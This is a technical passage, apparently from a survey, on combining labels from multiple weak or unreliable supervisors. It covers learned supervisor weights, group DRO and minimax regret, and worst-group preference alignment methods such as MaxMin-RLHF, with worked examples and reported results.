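The table gives results with three weak models that differed only in their random seeds. The first five rows show accuracy. The last row shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the untrained model's. For that row, the weak models first learned from judgments of helpfulness, then supervised the model's training for harmlessness.

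| Task | Weak models | Equal weights | RAVEN | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 43.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tumors in tissue images | 66.9% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Land use in satellite images | 26.2% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews (Qwen models) | 66.3% | 67.6% | 70.2% | 70.8% |
| Medical exam questions (70-billion-parameter student) | 25.7% | 26.1% | 27.7% | 36.4% |
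| Harmless replies | 59.8% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

The improvements of more than 30% that Jeon and colleagues report are relative increases in the performance gap recovered. On the image tasks, RAVEN recovered an average of 16.1% of the gap, compared with 10.4% for equal weights. The accuracy differences on those tasks are at most about one standard deviation between runs. On the Amazon reviews, the gain of 2.5 points is far larger than the variation between runs. On the medical questions, a student with a single weak supervisor reached 27.6%, so the extra supervisors hardly helped.

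In most runs, the weak model that was most accurate on the new data ended up with the highest weight, although the student was never given a correct label. Jeon and colleagues explain this by assuming that the weak models' combined prediction usually resembles the best model's prediction. The student first learns the combined prediction, then fits the best model most closely and gives it more weight. If most of the supervisors followed the same wrong rule, the same process would favor them.

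The objective can also favor a supervisor who is consistent but wrong. Among A, B and C, it favors A, whose noise floor is lowest. But a labeler who gives every item the same label has a noise floor of zero, and so does the labeler with the outdated rule. A student could reach a loss of zero by copying either. RAVEN relies on the first stage to start the student near the supervisors' consensus. When Jeon and colleagues let the weights change from the beginning, the average gap recovered on the image tasks fell from 16.1% to 12.9%.

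### An accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

Even if developers knew exactly how accurate each supervisor was, they might still choose the wrong one. Suppose a student learns to grade typed copies of essays from a teacher's grades. One teacher grades the handwritten originals and gives 9 points too many for neat handwriting and 9 too few for messy handwriting, each equally often. A second teacher is always 3 points too generous. The second teacher is more accurate, with an average squared error of 9 compared with 81 for the first. But if handwriting is unrelated to the text, the student can't learn the first teacher's mistakes and, with enough essays, will give the correct grades. If it trains on the second teacher's grades, it will learn to be 3 points too generous.

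For linear students and squared loss, Li and Cai prove that weights chosen to minimize the supervisors' own combined error can be arbitrarily worse than the best weights, measured by how far the student's loss ends up above the lowest it could reach. How often this matters in practice is unknown. In a synthetic test, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors were patterned and 0.70 when they were not.

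Unlabeled data can't reveal which errors the student absorbs. Li and Cai show this with inputs that have three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The two supervisors give the numbers

$$g_1=2u+z+v,\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v,$$

and the correct answer is either $\tfrac12u+v$ for every input or $-\tfrac12u-v$ for every input.

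If the first supervisor has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the student learns the part of the combined label that it can represent, which is $(4w-2)u+z$. In the first case, its loss is

$$\big(4w-2-\tfrac12\big)^2+1+1.$$

The first 1 comes from $z$, which both supervisors wrongly include, and the second comes from $v$, which the student can't use. The loss is lowest when $4w=2.5$, so $w=5/8$. In the second case, the sign of the $\tfrac12$ changes and the best weight is $3/8$.

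| | Correct answer is ½u + v | Correct answer is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Squared error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Best weights for the student | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student's loss with the best weights | 2 | 2 |
| Student's loss with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student's loss with the other case's weights | 3 | 3 |

The inputs, the supervisors' answers and every student the project could train are identical in the two cases, so no analysis of agreement can distinguish them, however much unlabeled data there is. Setting the weights by accuracy would also be slightly wrong here. In the first case, the combination whose own error is smallest has a weight of 0.7 on supervisor 1, which gives the student a loss of 2.09.

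A few correct labels are enough to choose the weights. The choice depends on how the correct answer varies with $u$, which the project can estimate by multiplying each correct label by $u$ and averaging. If the only possibilities are the two in the table, a single correct label shows which one holds, because the product is 1.5 or −0.5 in the first case and −1.5 or 0.5 in the second.

In general, choosing weights for $m$ supervisors requires at most $m-1$ such averages, however many parameters the student has. Li and Cai show that with $n$ correct labels, the student's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most $v_0^2(m-1)/n$, where $v_0^2$ is an upper limit on the expected squared label for any input. In the example, $v_0^2$ is 2.25, so 100 correct labels bring the expected excess below 0.023, compared with 0.25 for equal weights.

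### Choosing weights with a small trusted set

A trusted set can also show which kinds of input the student handles worst. Worst-group training is much safer on such a set because a high loss there comes from the student's mistakes rather than careless labeling.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, combined worst-group training with learned weights for annotators. Three people and three language models labeled 6,941 questions to a chatbot by type of harm and 28,194 responses as toxic or harmless. For each task, the researchers also had 1,000 examples with trusted labels, which they grouped by topic and correct label. A small network takes each text as input and assigns weights to its annotators, and the classifier trains on the weighted mixture of their labels. Before each update to the classifier, the algorithm takes a trial step,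 measures the classifier's loss on the worst trusted group, and adjusts the small network to reduce that loss.

The table compares this method with other methods that use group DRO. Snorkel and the Dawid–Skene method both infer the correct labels from patterns of agreement.

| Method | Questions, average | Questions, worst group | Responses, average | Responses, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
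| Majority vote | 74.9% | 68.2% | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Snorkel | 69.1% | 47.8% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Trusted examples only | 65.3% | 54.1% | 85.0% | 67.1% |
| Learned annotator weights | 78.4% | 69.4% | 89.8% | 77.8% |

The learned weights did best throughout, but they beat a majority vote by only about one point on the worst group of questions. Snorkel did much worse than a majority vote on the questions. Shared mistakes may partly explain this, since two of the six annotators were GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which Cheng and colleagues say are not independent. On the responses, training on 1,000 trusted examples alone produced a better classifier than training on the majority labels for all 28,194.

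*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* gives a weight to each example and ignores who labeled it. The method trains a network on most of the data, holds out a part such as 10%, and then retrains only the last layer on the held-out examples. An influence function estimates how a little more weight on example $i$ would change the loss on trusted group $k$:

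$$-\,g_k^\top H^{-1}g_i,$$

where $g_k$ and $g_i$ are the gradients for the group and the example, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a single layer, $H$ is small enough to compute. The algorithm raises the weight of examples that would reduce the loss on the trusted groups, with most attention to the groups where that loss is highest.

With clean labels, the method's worst-group accuracy averaged 82.5% over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, about the same as group DRO's 82.0%. The method doesn't require group labels for the training data. When the researchers flipped labels in the held-out Waterbirds examples, it gave weights close to zero to almost all the mislabeled examples from rare groups. For A, B and C, such a method could remove many of C's mistakes and keep C's correct labels, which a single weight for C cannot do. It lowers average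 accuracy, as do many methods for protecting the worst group.

### Inputs that only one supervisor covers

Giving an unreliable supervisor a low weight does little harm if others label the same kinds of input. But suppose only C labels one rare kind of scan, which makes up 5% of the hospital's work. C is right 70% of the time, so with enough of C's labels a student could learn to classify these scans correctly. If the project drops C, the student has no labels for them. Even if it does no better than guessing on these scans, its overall error rises by only 2.5 points, so the failure could be easy to miss when looking at the average.

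Giving C's labels a small weight is less drastic than giving them none. A very flexible student could still learn the rare scans, since no other labels conflict with C's there. A simpler student has to trade accuracy on the rare scans against accuracy on the rest, and the voting weights count each of A's labels 3.5 times as much as each of C's. The project also can't use agreement to measure C's reliability on the rare scans, because nobody else labels them. C might be careless with routine work but expert at these cases.

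One solution is to compare supervisors only on the inputs they have in common. In Cheng and colleagues' method, the annotators' weights add up to 1 for every text, so a text with a single annotator would still count in full. Another solution is to judge each label separately. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates the probability that a weak model's answer is correct from features of the input and the answer, so the same model can get a high estimate on one kind of input and a low estimate on another.

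The evidence for such detailed weights is mixed. Guan and colleagues let the doctors' weights depend on the image and got an error of 20.63%, no better than the 20.58% with fixed weights. Jeon and colleagues did better with one weight per weak model than with a separate weight for every example, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimizing so many weights.

A trusted set has the same gap if it contains none of the rare inputs. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen examples all miss a kind of input with frequency $p$ is $(1-p)^n$. If a kind of input occurs once in a thousand cases, 1,000 randomly chosen trusted examples have a 37% chance of including none. Li and Cai prove that the same factor limits how well any method can choose weights using correct labels on randomly chosen examples. Developers who know about a rare kind of input should therefore deliberately include some examples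 of it in the trusted set.

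## What a student trained for its worst supervisor predicts

Suppose that every supervisor labels the same kinds of input and supplies unlimited labels, and that the student can represent any pattern in them. The student's predictions then depend only on the training objective. Pooled training teaches it to match the average supervisor. Worst-group training teaches it a compromise that is not too far from any supervisor's labels. This compromise is sometimes correct, but it can also be far from the truth.

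### The compromise under squared loss

As before, let $m_k(x)$ be supervisor $k$'s average label for input $x$ and $v_k$ the variance of its labels around that average. If the adversary's weights are $q_k$, the best student predicts the weighted average $f_q(x)=\sum_k q_k m_k(x)$, and its weighted loss is

$$\sum_k q_k v_k+\sum_k q_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m_k(x)-f_q(x))^2\big].$$

The first sum is the supervisors' average noise, and the second measures how much they disagree with one another. In equilibrium, the group DRO adversary maximizes their total. Under minimax regret the first sum drops out, so the adversary maximizes only the disagreement.

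Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, prove that both solutions are weighted averages of this kind. For two supervisors, group DRO gives the first a weight of

$$q_1=\frac12+\frac{v_1-v_2}{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m_1(x)-m_2(x))^2\big]},$$

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. (The paper prints this without the 2 in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its own general formula.) With equal noise, each supervisor gets half the weight. Extra noise raises a supervisor's weight, but less so when the two disagree strongly.

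The two essay teachers' grades have variances of 100 and 16. If the noisier teacher is 12 points too generous and the other is accurate on average, worst-group training gives the noisier one 79% of the weight, and the student is 9.5 points too generous. Under minimax regret, the student would be 6 points too generous.

The regret on supervisor $k$ is $\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-m_k(x))^2]$, the squared distance between the student and that supervisor's average labels. Minimizing the largest regret therefore puts the student at the center of the smallest ball that contains all the supervisors. Mo and colleagues prove this for linear students and show that only supervisors on the surface of the ball receive weight, so adding more supervisors inside the ball would not move its center.

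If the supervisors' averages are points on a floor, noise can be shown by raising supervisor $k$ to a height of $\sqrt{v_k}$ above its point. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from a student on the floor to the raised supervisor is the squared distance along the floor plus $v_k$, and this sum is the raw loss. Group DRO puts the student at the spot on the floor that minimizes the distance to the farthest raised supervisor. If one supervisor is much higher than the rest, that spot is directly beneath it.

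### The compromise under log loss

Under log loss, entropy replaces variance. The entropy of a label is the average negative logarithm of its probability. It is zero if the label is certain and $\ln 2$ if two labels are equally likely.

Let $P_k$ be the probabilities with which supervisor $k$ gives each label to an input. For fixed supervisor weights $q_k$, the best student predicts the mixture $P_q=\sum_k q_kP_k$, and its weighted loss is the entropy $H(P_q)$, averaged over inputs. Group DRO therefore selects the weights that make the mixture's labels hardest to predict.

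This is a case of a general result that Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace back to Topsøe in 1979. If a decision maker knows only that the true distribution belongs to some family, then under broad conditions the member with the highest entropy also minimizes the worst-case log loss. With supervisors as the family, the cautious student imitates the least predictable mixture of them. People often recommend maximum entropy as a cautious choice when little is known. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticize it, and they warn that all minimax methods have problems.

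Minimax regret subtracts each supervisor's own entropy, so the adversary maximizes

$$H(P_q)-\sum_k q_kH(P_k).$$

This quantity is the mutual information between the label and the identity of the supervisor who gave it, so the regret solution is the mixture whose labels carry the most information about which supervisor gave them.

Information theorists call this equality the redundancy–capacity theorem. Here the choice of supervisor is a signal sent through a noisy channel, and the label is the distorted version that arrives. The channel's capacity, the most information it can carry, equals the smallest possible worst-case regret. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes this number as the "radius" of the family of distributions, so log loss also has a smallest ball, measured by KL divergence instead of squared distance.

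The highest-entropy mixture of A, B and C is C alone, with an entropy of 0.611. The mixture whose labels give the most information about who produced them is 56% A and 44% C. For someone who knows the correct answer, one label from this mixture gives 0.060 units of information about whether A or C produced it. This equals the largest regret found earlier for the same solution, and is about 9% of the information needed to identify the labeler with certainty.

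### An example with biased supervisors

Suppose the correct value is 0 for every input, and three supervisors give labels that average 0, 0.2 and 1. The third supervisor's labels are noisier, with a variance of 1.2, compared with 0.1 for each of the others.

| Student's prediction | Where it comes from | Squared error | Largest regret | Largest raw loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The truth | 0 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
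| 0.2 | Median of the supervisors' averages | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| 0.4 | Pooled training with equal shares | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | Minimax regret | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| 1 | Group DRO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Group DRO returns the third supervisor's average because the student that predicts it still has a higher loss on the third supervisor (1.20) than on the others (1.10 and 0.74). The truth is the worst prediction in the table when predictions are ranked by their largest raw loss, and this ranking is the exact reverse of the ranking by squared error.

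Noise accounts for only part of the error. If the third supervisor's variance were 0.1 like the others', group DRO would predict 0.5, as minimax regret does. As the variance rises from 0.1 to 1.1, the prediction moves steadily from 0.5 to 1. The remaining half unit of error comes from the third supervisor's systematic mistake, and correcting for noise would not remove it.

Adding more good supervisors would not help minimax regret or group DRO either. With 97 more like the first, pooled training would predict 0.012 and the median would be 0, but minimax regret would still give 0.5 and group DRO 1. With only the original three supervisors, raising the third's average from 1 to 10 would leave the median at 0.2 but move pooled training to 3.4 and minimax regret to 5. One consistently wrong supervisor can therefore pull the minimax regret solution arbitrarily far from the truth, by half the supervisor's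 own error.

The same happens with log loss when labels are perfectly consistent. Suppose 99 supervisors label every input correctly, and one gives the opposite label on a tenth of the inputs. On that tenth, a student trained on the pooled labels gives the correct label a 99% probability. Group DRO and minimax regret both give it 50%, because they treat the 99 as one position and the dissenter as another.

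Wang and colleagues instead extend the older method that subtracts the loss of a student that always predicts zero. The solution is whichever weighted average of the supervisors is closest to zero, which tends to keep patterns the supervisors share and remove those whose direction varies among them. It predicts 0 in the example only because the truth happens to be zero. If the truth and everyone's labels were 10 lower, it would predict −9, the third supervisor's average.

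### When the compromise is the truth

Under squared loss, both objectives recover the truth if every supervisor is right on average. The true answer then minimizes every supervisor's loss, so it doesn't matter how the adversary distributes the weight. Noise affects only how many labels the student needs.

If some supervisors have systematic errors, those errors must cancel for minimax regret to give the truth. They cancel when the supervisors with the largest errors are all equally far from the truth and some weighted average of their errors is zero. Two teachers, one 8 points too generous and the other 8 points too strict, satisfy this condition. Adding a third teacher who is 2 points too generous would not change the result.

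The condition for group DRO is the same except that noise also counts. The supervisors with the largest total error (variance plus squared systematic error) must be tied, and their systematic errors must cancel. One supervisor can satisfy this condition alone. If the supervisor with the largest total error makes only random mistakes, group DRO gives exactly the right answer.

So group DRO is sometimes closer to the truth than minimax regret. Suppose that the teacher with the variance of 100 is accurate on average, and the one with the variance of 16 is 8 points too generous. If the student predicts the true value, its total errors for the two teachers are 100 and 80, so group DRO follows the accurate teacher and makes no error, while minimax regret is 4 points too generous. In the example above, moving the large variance from the third supervisor to the first would change group DRO's prediction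 from 1 to 0. But developers who don't know which supervisors are biased have no reason to expect the noisiest one to be the least biased.

Log loss is more sensitive to label noise because random flips don't average out. Unless the project corrects for the flip rates, they will affect the student's confidence even if no supervisor has a systematic error. The label the student rates most likely is still correct if the correct label is the most likely one under the adversary's chosen mixture.

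Minimax regret offers a guarantee when the project can't tell which supervisor is right. If the truth is one of the supervisors' averages, or any mixture of them, the center of the ball has the smallest possible worst-case error. In the example, a student that predicts 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25 whichever supervisor is correct. The limit is 0.36 for the pooled prediction of 0.4 and 0.64 for the median. Using minimax regret reduces accuracy whenever most of the supervisors are right.

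Mo and colleagues extend the guarantee to supervisors who were not in the training data. They treat the $K$ observed groups as a sample from a larger population and bound the regret on the worst group in that population. The extra error from observing only $K$ groups shrinks roughly as $(\log K/K)^{1/\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means that extreme groups are rarer in the sample. The guarantee would suit a project meant to predict what the next labeler will say. If the goal is correct answers, it helps only if some labelers, or mixtures of them, are correct.

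### Errors that every supervisor shares

Suppose all three supervisors in the example learned from a faulty manual that adds 0.3 to every label. The solutions of pooled training, group DRO and minimax regret all move up by 0.3, and every loss and regret stays the same. Mo and colleagues count this property, regression equivariance, as an advantage because the student learns a pattern that all the groups share without changing it. The student also learns a mistake that they all share, such as the added 0.3.

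The largest regret therefore measures disagreement among the supervisors, not error. If all three supervisors gave 1 every time, a student that predicted 1 would have zero regret for each and would be wrong about everything. Kohli's nine language-model judges were sometimes all wrong together, and only labels from outside the group could reveal this.

### When supervisors differ in values

Sometimes there is no correct answer, so the compromise is not an error. Suppose three groups of users want a chatbot's bluntness set to 0, 0.2 and 1. A setting of 0.5 leaves the least satisfied group as close as possible to what it wants, which might be what the developer is aiming for.

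Developers often train chatbots on preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to write responses with high scores while staying close to its original behavior. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

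$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores. A single reward model averages over everyone. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that this puts minority groups at a disadvantage through the construction of the objective itself, before anyone has deployed the chatbot.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured the disadvantage with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%, which is worse than chance for the minority. They also proved a lower limit on how far a chatbot trained with one reward model falls short of the best chatbot for a given group. The limit rises as the group's share of the raters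 falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

Their alternative applies the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. The method has three parts:

1. Train several reward models. Assign each rater to the model that best explains that rater's choices, retrain each model on its own raters, and repeat until the assignments settle.
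2. Find the group whose reward model gives the current chatbot the lowest average score.
3. Update the chatbot to raise that score, then return to step 2.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on a chatbot with 7 billion parameters and three pairs of groups with different tastes. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the original's.

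| Raters | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, first group 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first group | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Pair 1, second group | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Pair 2, first group | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Pair 2, second group | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Pair 3, first group | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, second group | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

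The gains over the last column are large, but the middle column is the fairer comparison because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have had equal numbers of raters from both groups. Over the middle column, the second groups gained 4.3 points on average and the first groups gained 1.4. The test used 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) varied the minority's size in an experiment with film reviews. MaxMin-RLHF served both groups about equally well only once the minority reached about 20%. Below that, the minority's separate reward model had too few examples to be accurate. Their own method adds a layer shared by all groups, which learns common traits from everyone's comparisons, and gives each group its own weights on those traits. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

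### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO more directly. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, usually stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a different technique.) It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a reward model. The DPO loss on a comparison is low if the preferred response is more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the original model. The method minimizes the largest average DPO loss of any group.

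Each training step draws a comparison from one group, then updates that group's weight and the chatbot as in group DRO. The algorithm divides the loss by the group's share of the data, so small groups don't fall behind just because training draws them less often.

The researchers tested a squared-loss version on a 2-billion-parameter model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Averaged over five runs, it lowered the worst loss for any country, raised the worst accuracy, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. The weight moved to the two countries where the model was least accurate at the start. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt, with 570 examples, and Japan, with 712, the most of any country, so a shortage of data was probably not the reason.

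Two features of this experiment kept label noise from interfering. First, for each question, the researchers treated a country's most common answer as the preferred one and a random other answer as the rejected one. Because they did this however divided the country was, no country's labels contained random disagreement. Second, the prompt named the country, so the model could give a different answer for each one and didn't have to learn a single compromise, as it does in MaxMin-RLHF. The weights then mostly determine which countries training focuses on.

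Ramesh and colleagues say the method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty. They also offer a setting that trades worst-group performance against average performance.

### Later variants

Researchers have since generalized these objectives. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats MaxMin-RLHF as the worst case, $p=-\infty$, in a family of rules for combining rewards controlled by an exponent $p$. *MPO* (2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF amounts to optimizing a weighted combination of rewards under the least favorable weights, the same structure as group DRO. *TPO* (2026) points out that earlier group methods treat each group's data as fixed, and adds worst-case changes in the prompts and preferences within a group.

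*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the idea to choosing among finished models. It assigns each model a probability to do well for the least favorable mixture of raters, who are grouped by the language of their prompts in one dataset and by ethnic group in another. The mixture can differ from the groups' estimated shares only by a limited amount, which shrinks as the number of votes grows. On real language model leaderboards, the method spread the probability over more models to handle conflicts between the groups' preferences.

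An objection to all worst-group rules is that they reward exaggeration. If the group that wants a bluntness of 1 claims to want 2, the minimax-regret choice moves from 0.5 to 1, which is what the group wanted, while the median stays the same.

### How careless raters can look like an underserved group

A high loss may mean that a chatbot ignores a group's values, or that the group's raters choose carelessly. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a result that explains why these two causes are hard to tell apart. Under their assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal chatbot, designed for that group alone, has the highest entropy, meaning that it chooses most evenly among possible responses. Raters who barely distinguish good responses from bad ones produce such a chatbot.

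Suppose supervisors A and C compare pairs of responses and flip 5% and 30% of their choices, respectively. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the better response 2.94 higher than the worse one for A, but only 0.85 higher for C. Suppose also that the two scores in each pair average zero, the original chatbot picks either response half the time, and the penalty for departing from it has strength 1. C's average reward is then lower than A's for any chatbot that favors the better response, so MaxMin-RLHF trains for C. The resulting chatbot picks the better response 70% of the time, the same rate as with group DRO. If the pool included the coin-flipping D, training would not change the chatbot.

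Careless raters can even take the protection away from a real minority. Suppose a majority and a minority want opposite responses to a fifth of the prompts, and each group flips 5% of its choices. A third group, the careless raters, shares the majority's views but flips 30% of its choices. The table shows log losses for a chatbot that has fitted the majority perfectly.

| Group | Loss now | Lowest possible loss | Regret |
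|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Minority | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Careless raters | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Group DRO puts its weight on the careless raters at both the start and the end of training. Even a model that fits them exactly has a loss of 0.61 on them and only 0.55 on the minority, so the minority gets no weight. The next table compares the three objectives, assuming that the model can identify the disputed prompts but not which group is asking. Pooled training uses a population of 80% majority, 10% minority and 10% careless raters.

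| Objective | Probability of the majority's choice, undisputed prompts | Probability of the majority's choice, disputed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 93% | 84% |
| Group DRO | 70% | 70% |
| Minimax regret | 89% | 50% |

Group DRO makes the model less certain on every prompt and still favors the majority on prompts where the two groups disagree. Minimax regret gives equal probability to what each group wants on those prompts, with little loss on the others.

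Some recent work does compare each group's results with the best that group could get. *PAFO* (2026) estimates the best performance attainable for each minority by further training a general reward model on that minority's data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares each group's welfare with the best that any feasible choice could give it.

Regret doesn't help if the groups are badly drawn. Suppose a country has two equal camps with firm and opposite wishes. Its pooled choices look like coin flips, so its lowest possible loss is high and its regret is low, even though the chatbot may be failing half its people. Assigning raters to groups by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, could separate the camps. But it could also put the careless raters in their own group, because a reward model that gives nearly equal scores fits random choices better than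 a confident one does.

### The opposite mistake

Methods that correct for noise can treat a minority's preferences as bad data. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which trains image generators, counts noisy labels as minority preferences and corrects both toward the view of the general public. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight $w$, the probability that the rater reported the true preference and not its opposite. The method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and lowers the weight of the few that don't fit. If 5% of raters sincerely wanted something different, the method would lower the weight of their comparisons too.

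Deciding between the two explanations takes more labels per item than many datasets contain. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that three people each labeled as hateful, offensive or neither. When one person disagrees with the other two, that person may have a different threshold for what counts as hateful or may have misread the post, and three labels aren't enough to tell which. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that disagreement can come from an ambiguous question. There is some evidence that disagreement is worth keeping. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), training on all the ratings reduced toxic output more than training on majority votes did.

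Asking raters to repeat some comparisons would help, because people with unusual values should mostly give the same answers again, while careless raters will often contradict themselves. Each rater would need to make a reasonable number of comparisons. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated raters' reliability on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. The average was 0.646, with a long tail of raters below 0.4. Most raters in that tail had labeled too few examples for a stable estimate, so their low scores were not evidence of carelessness or of different values.
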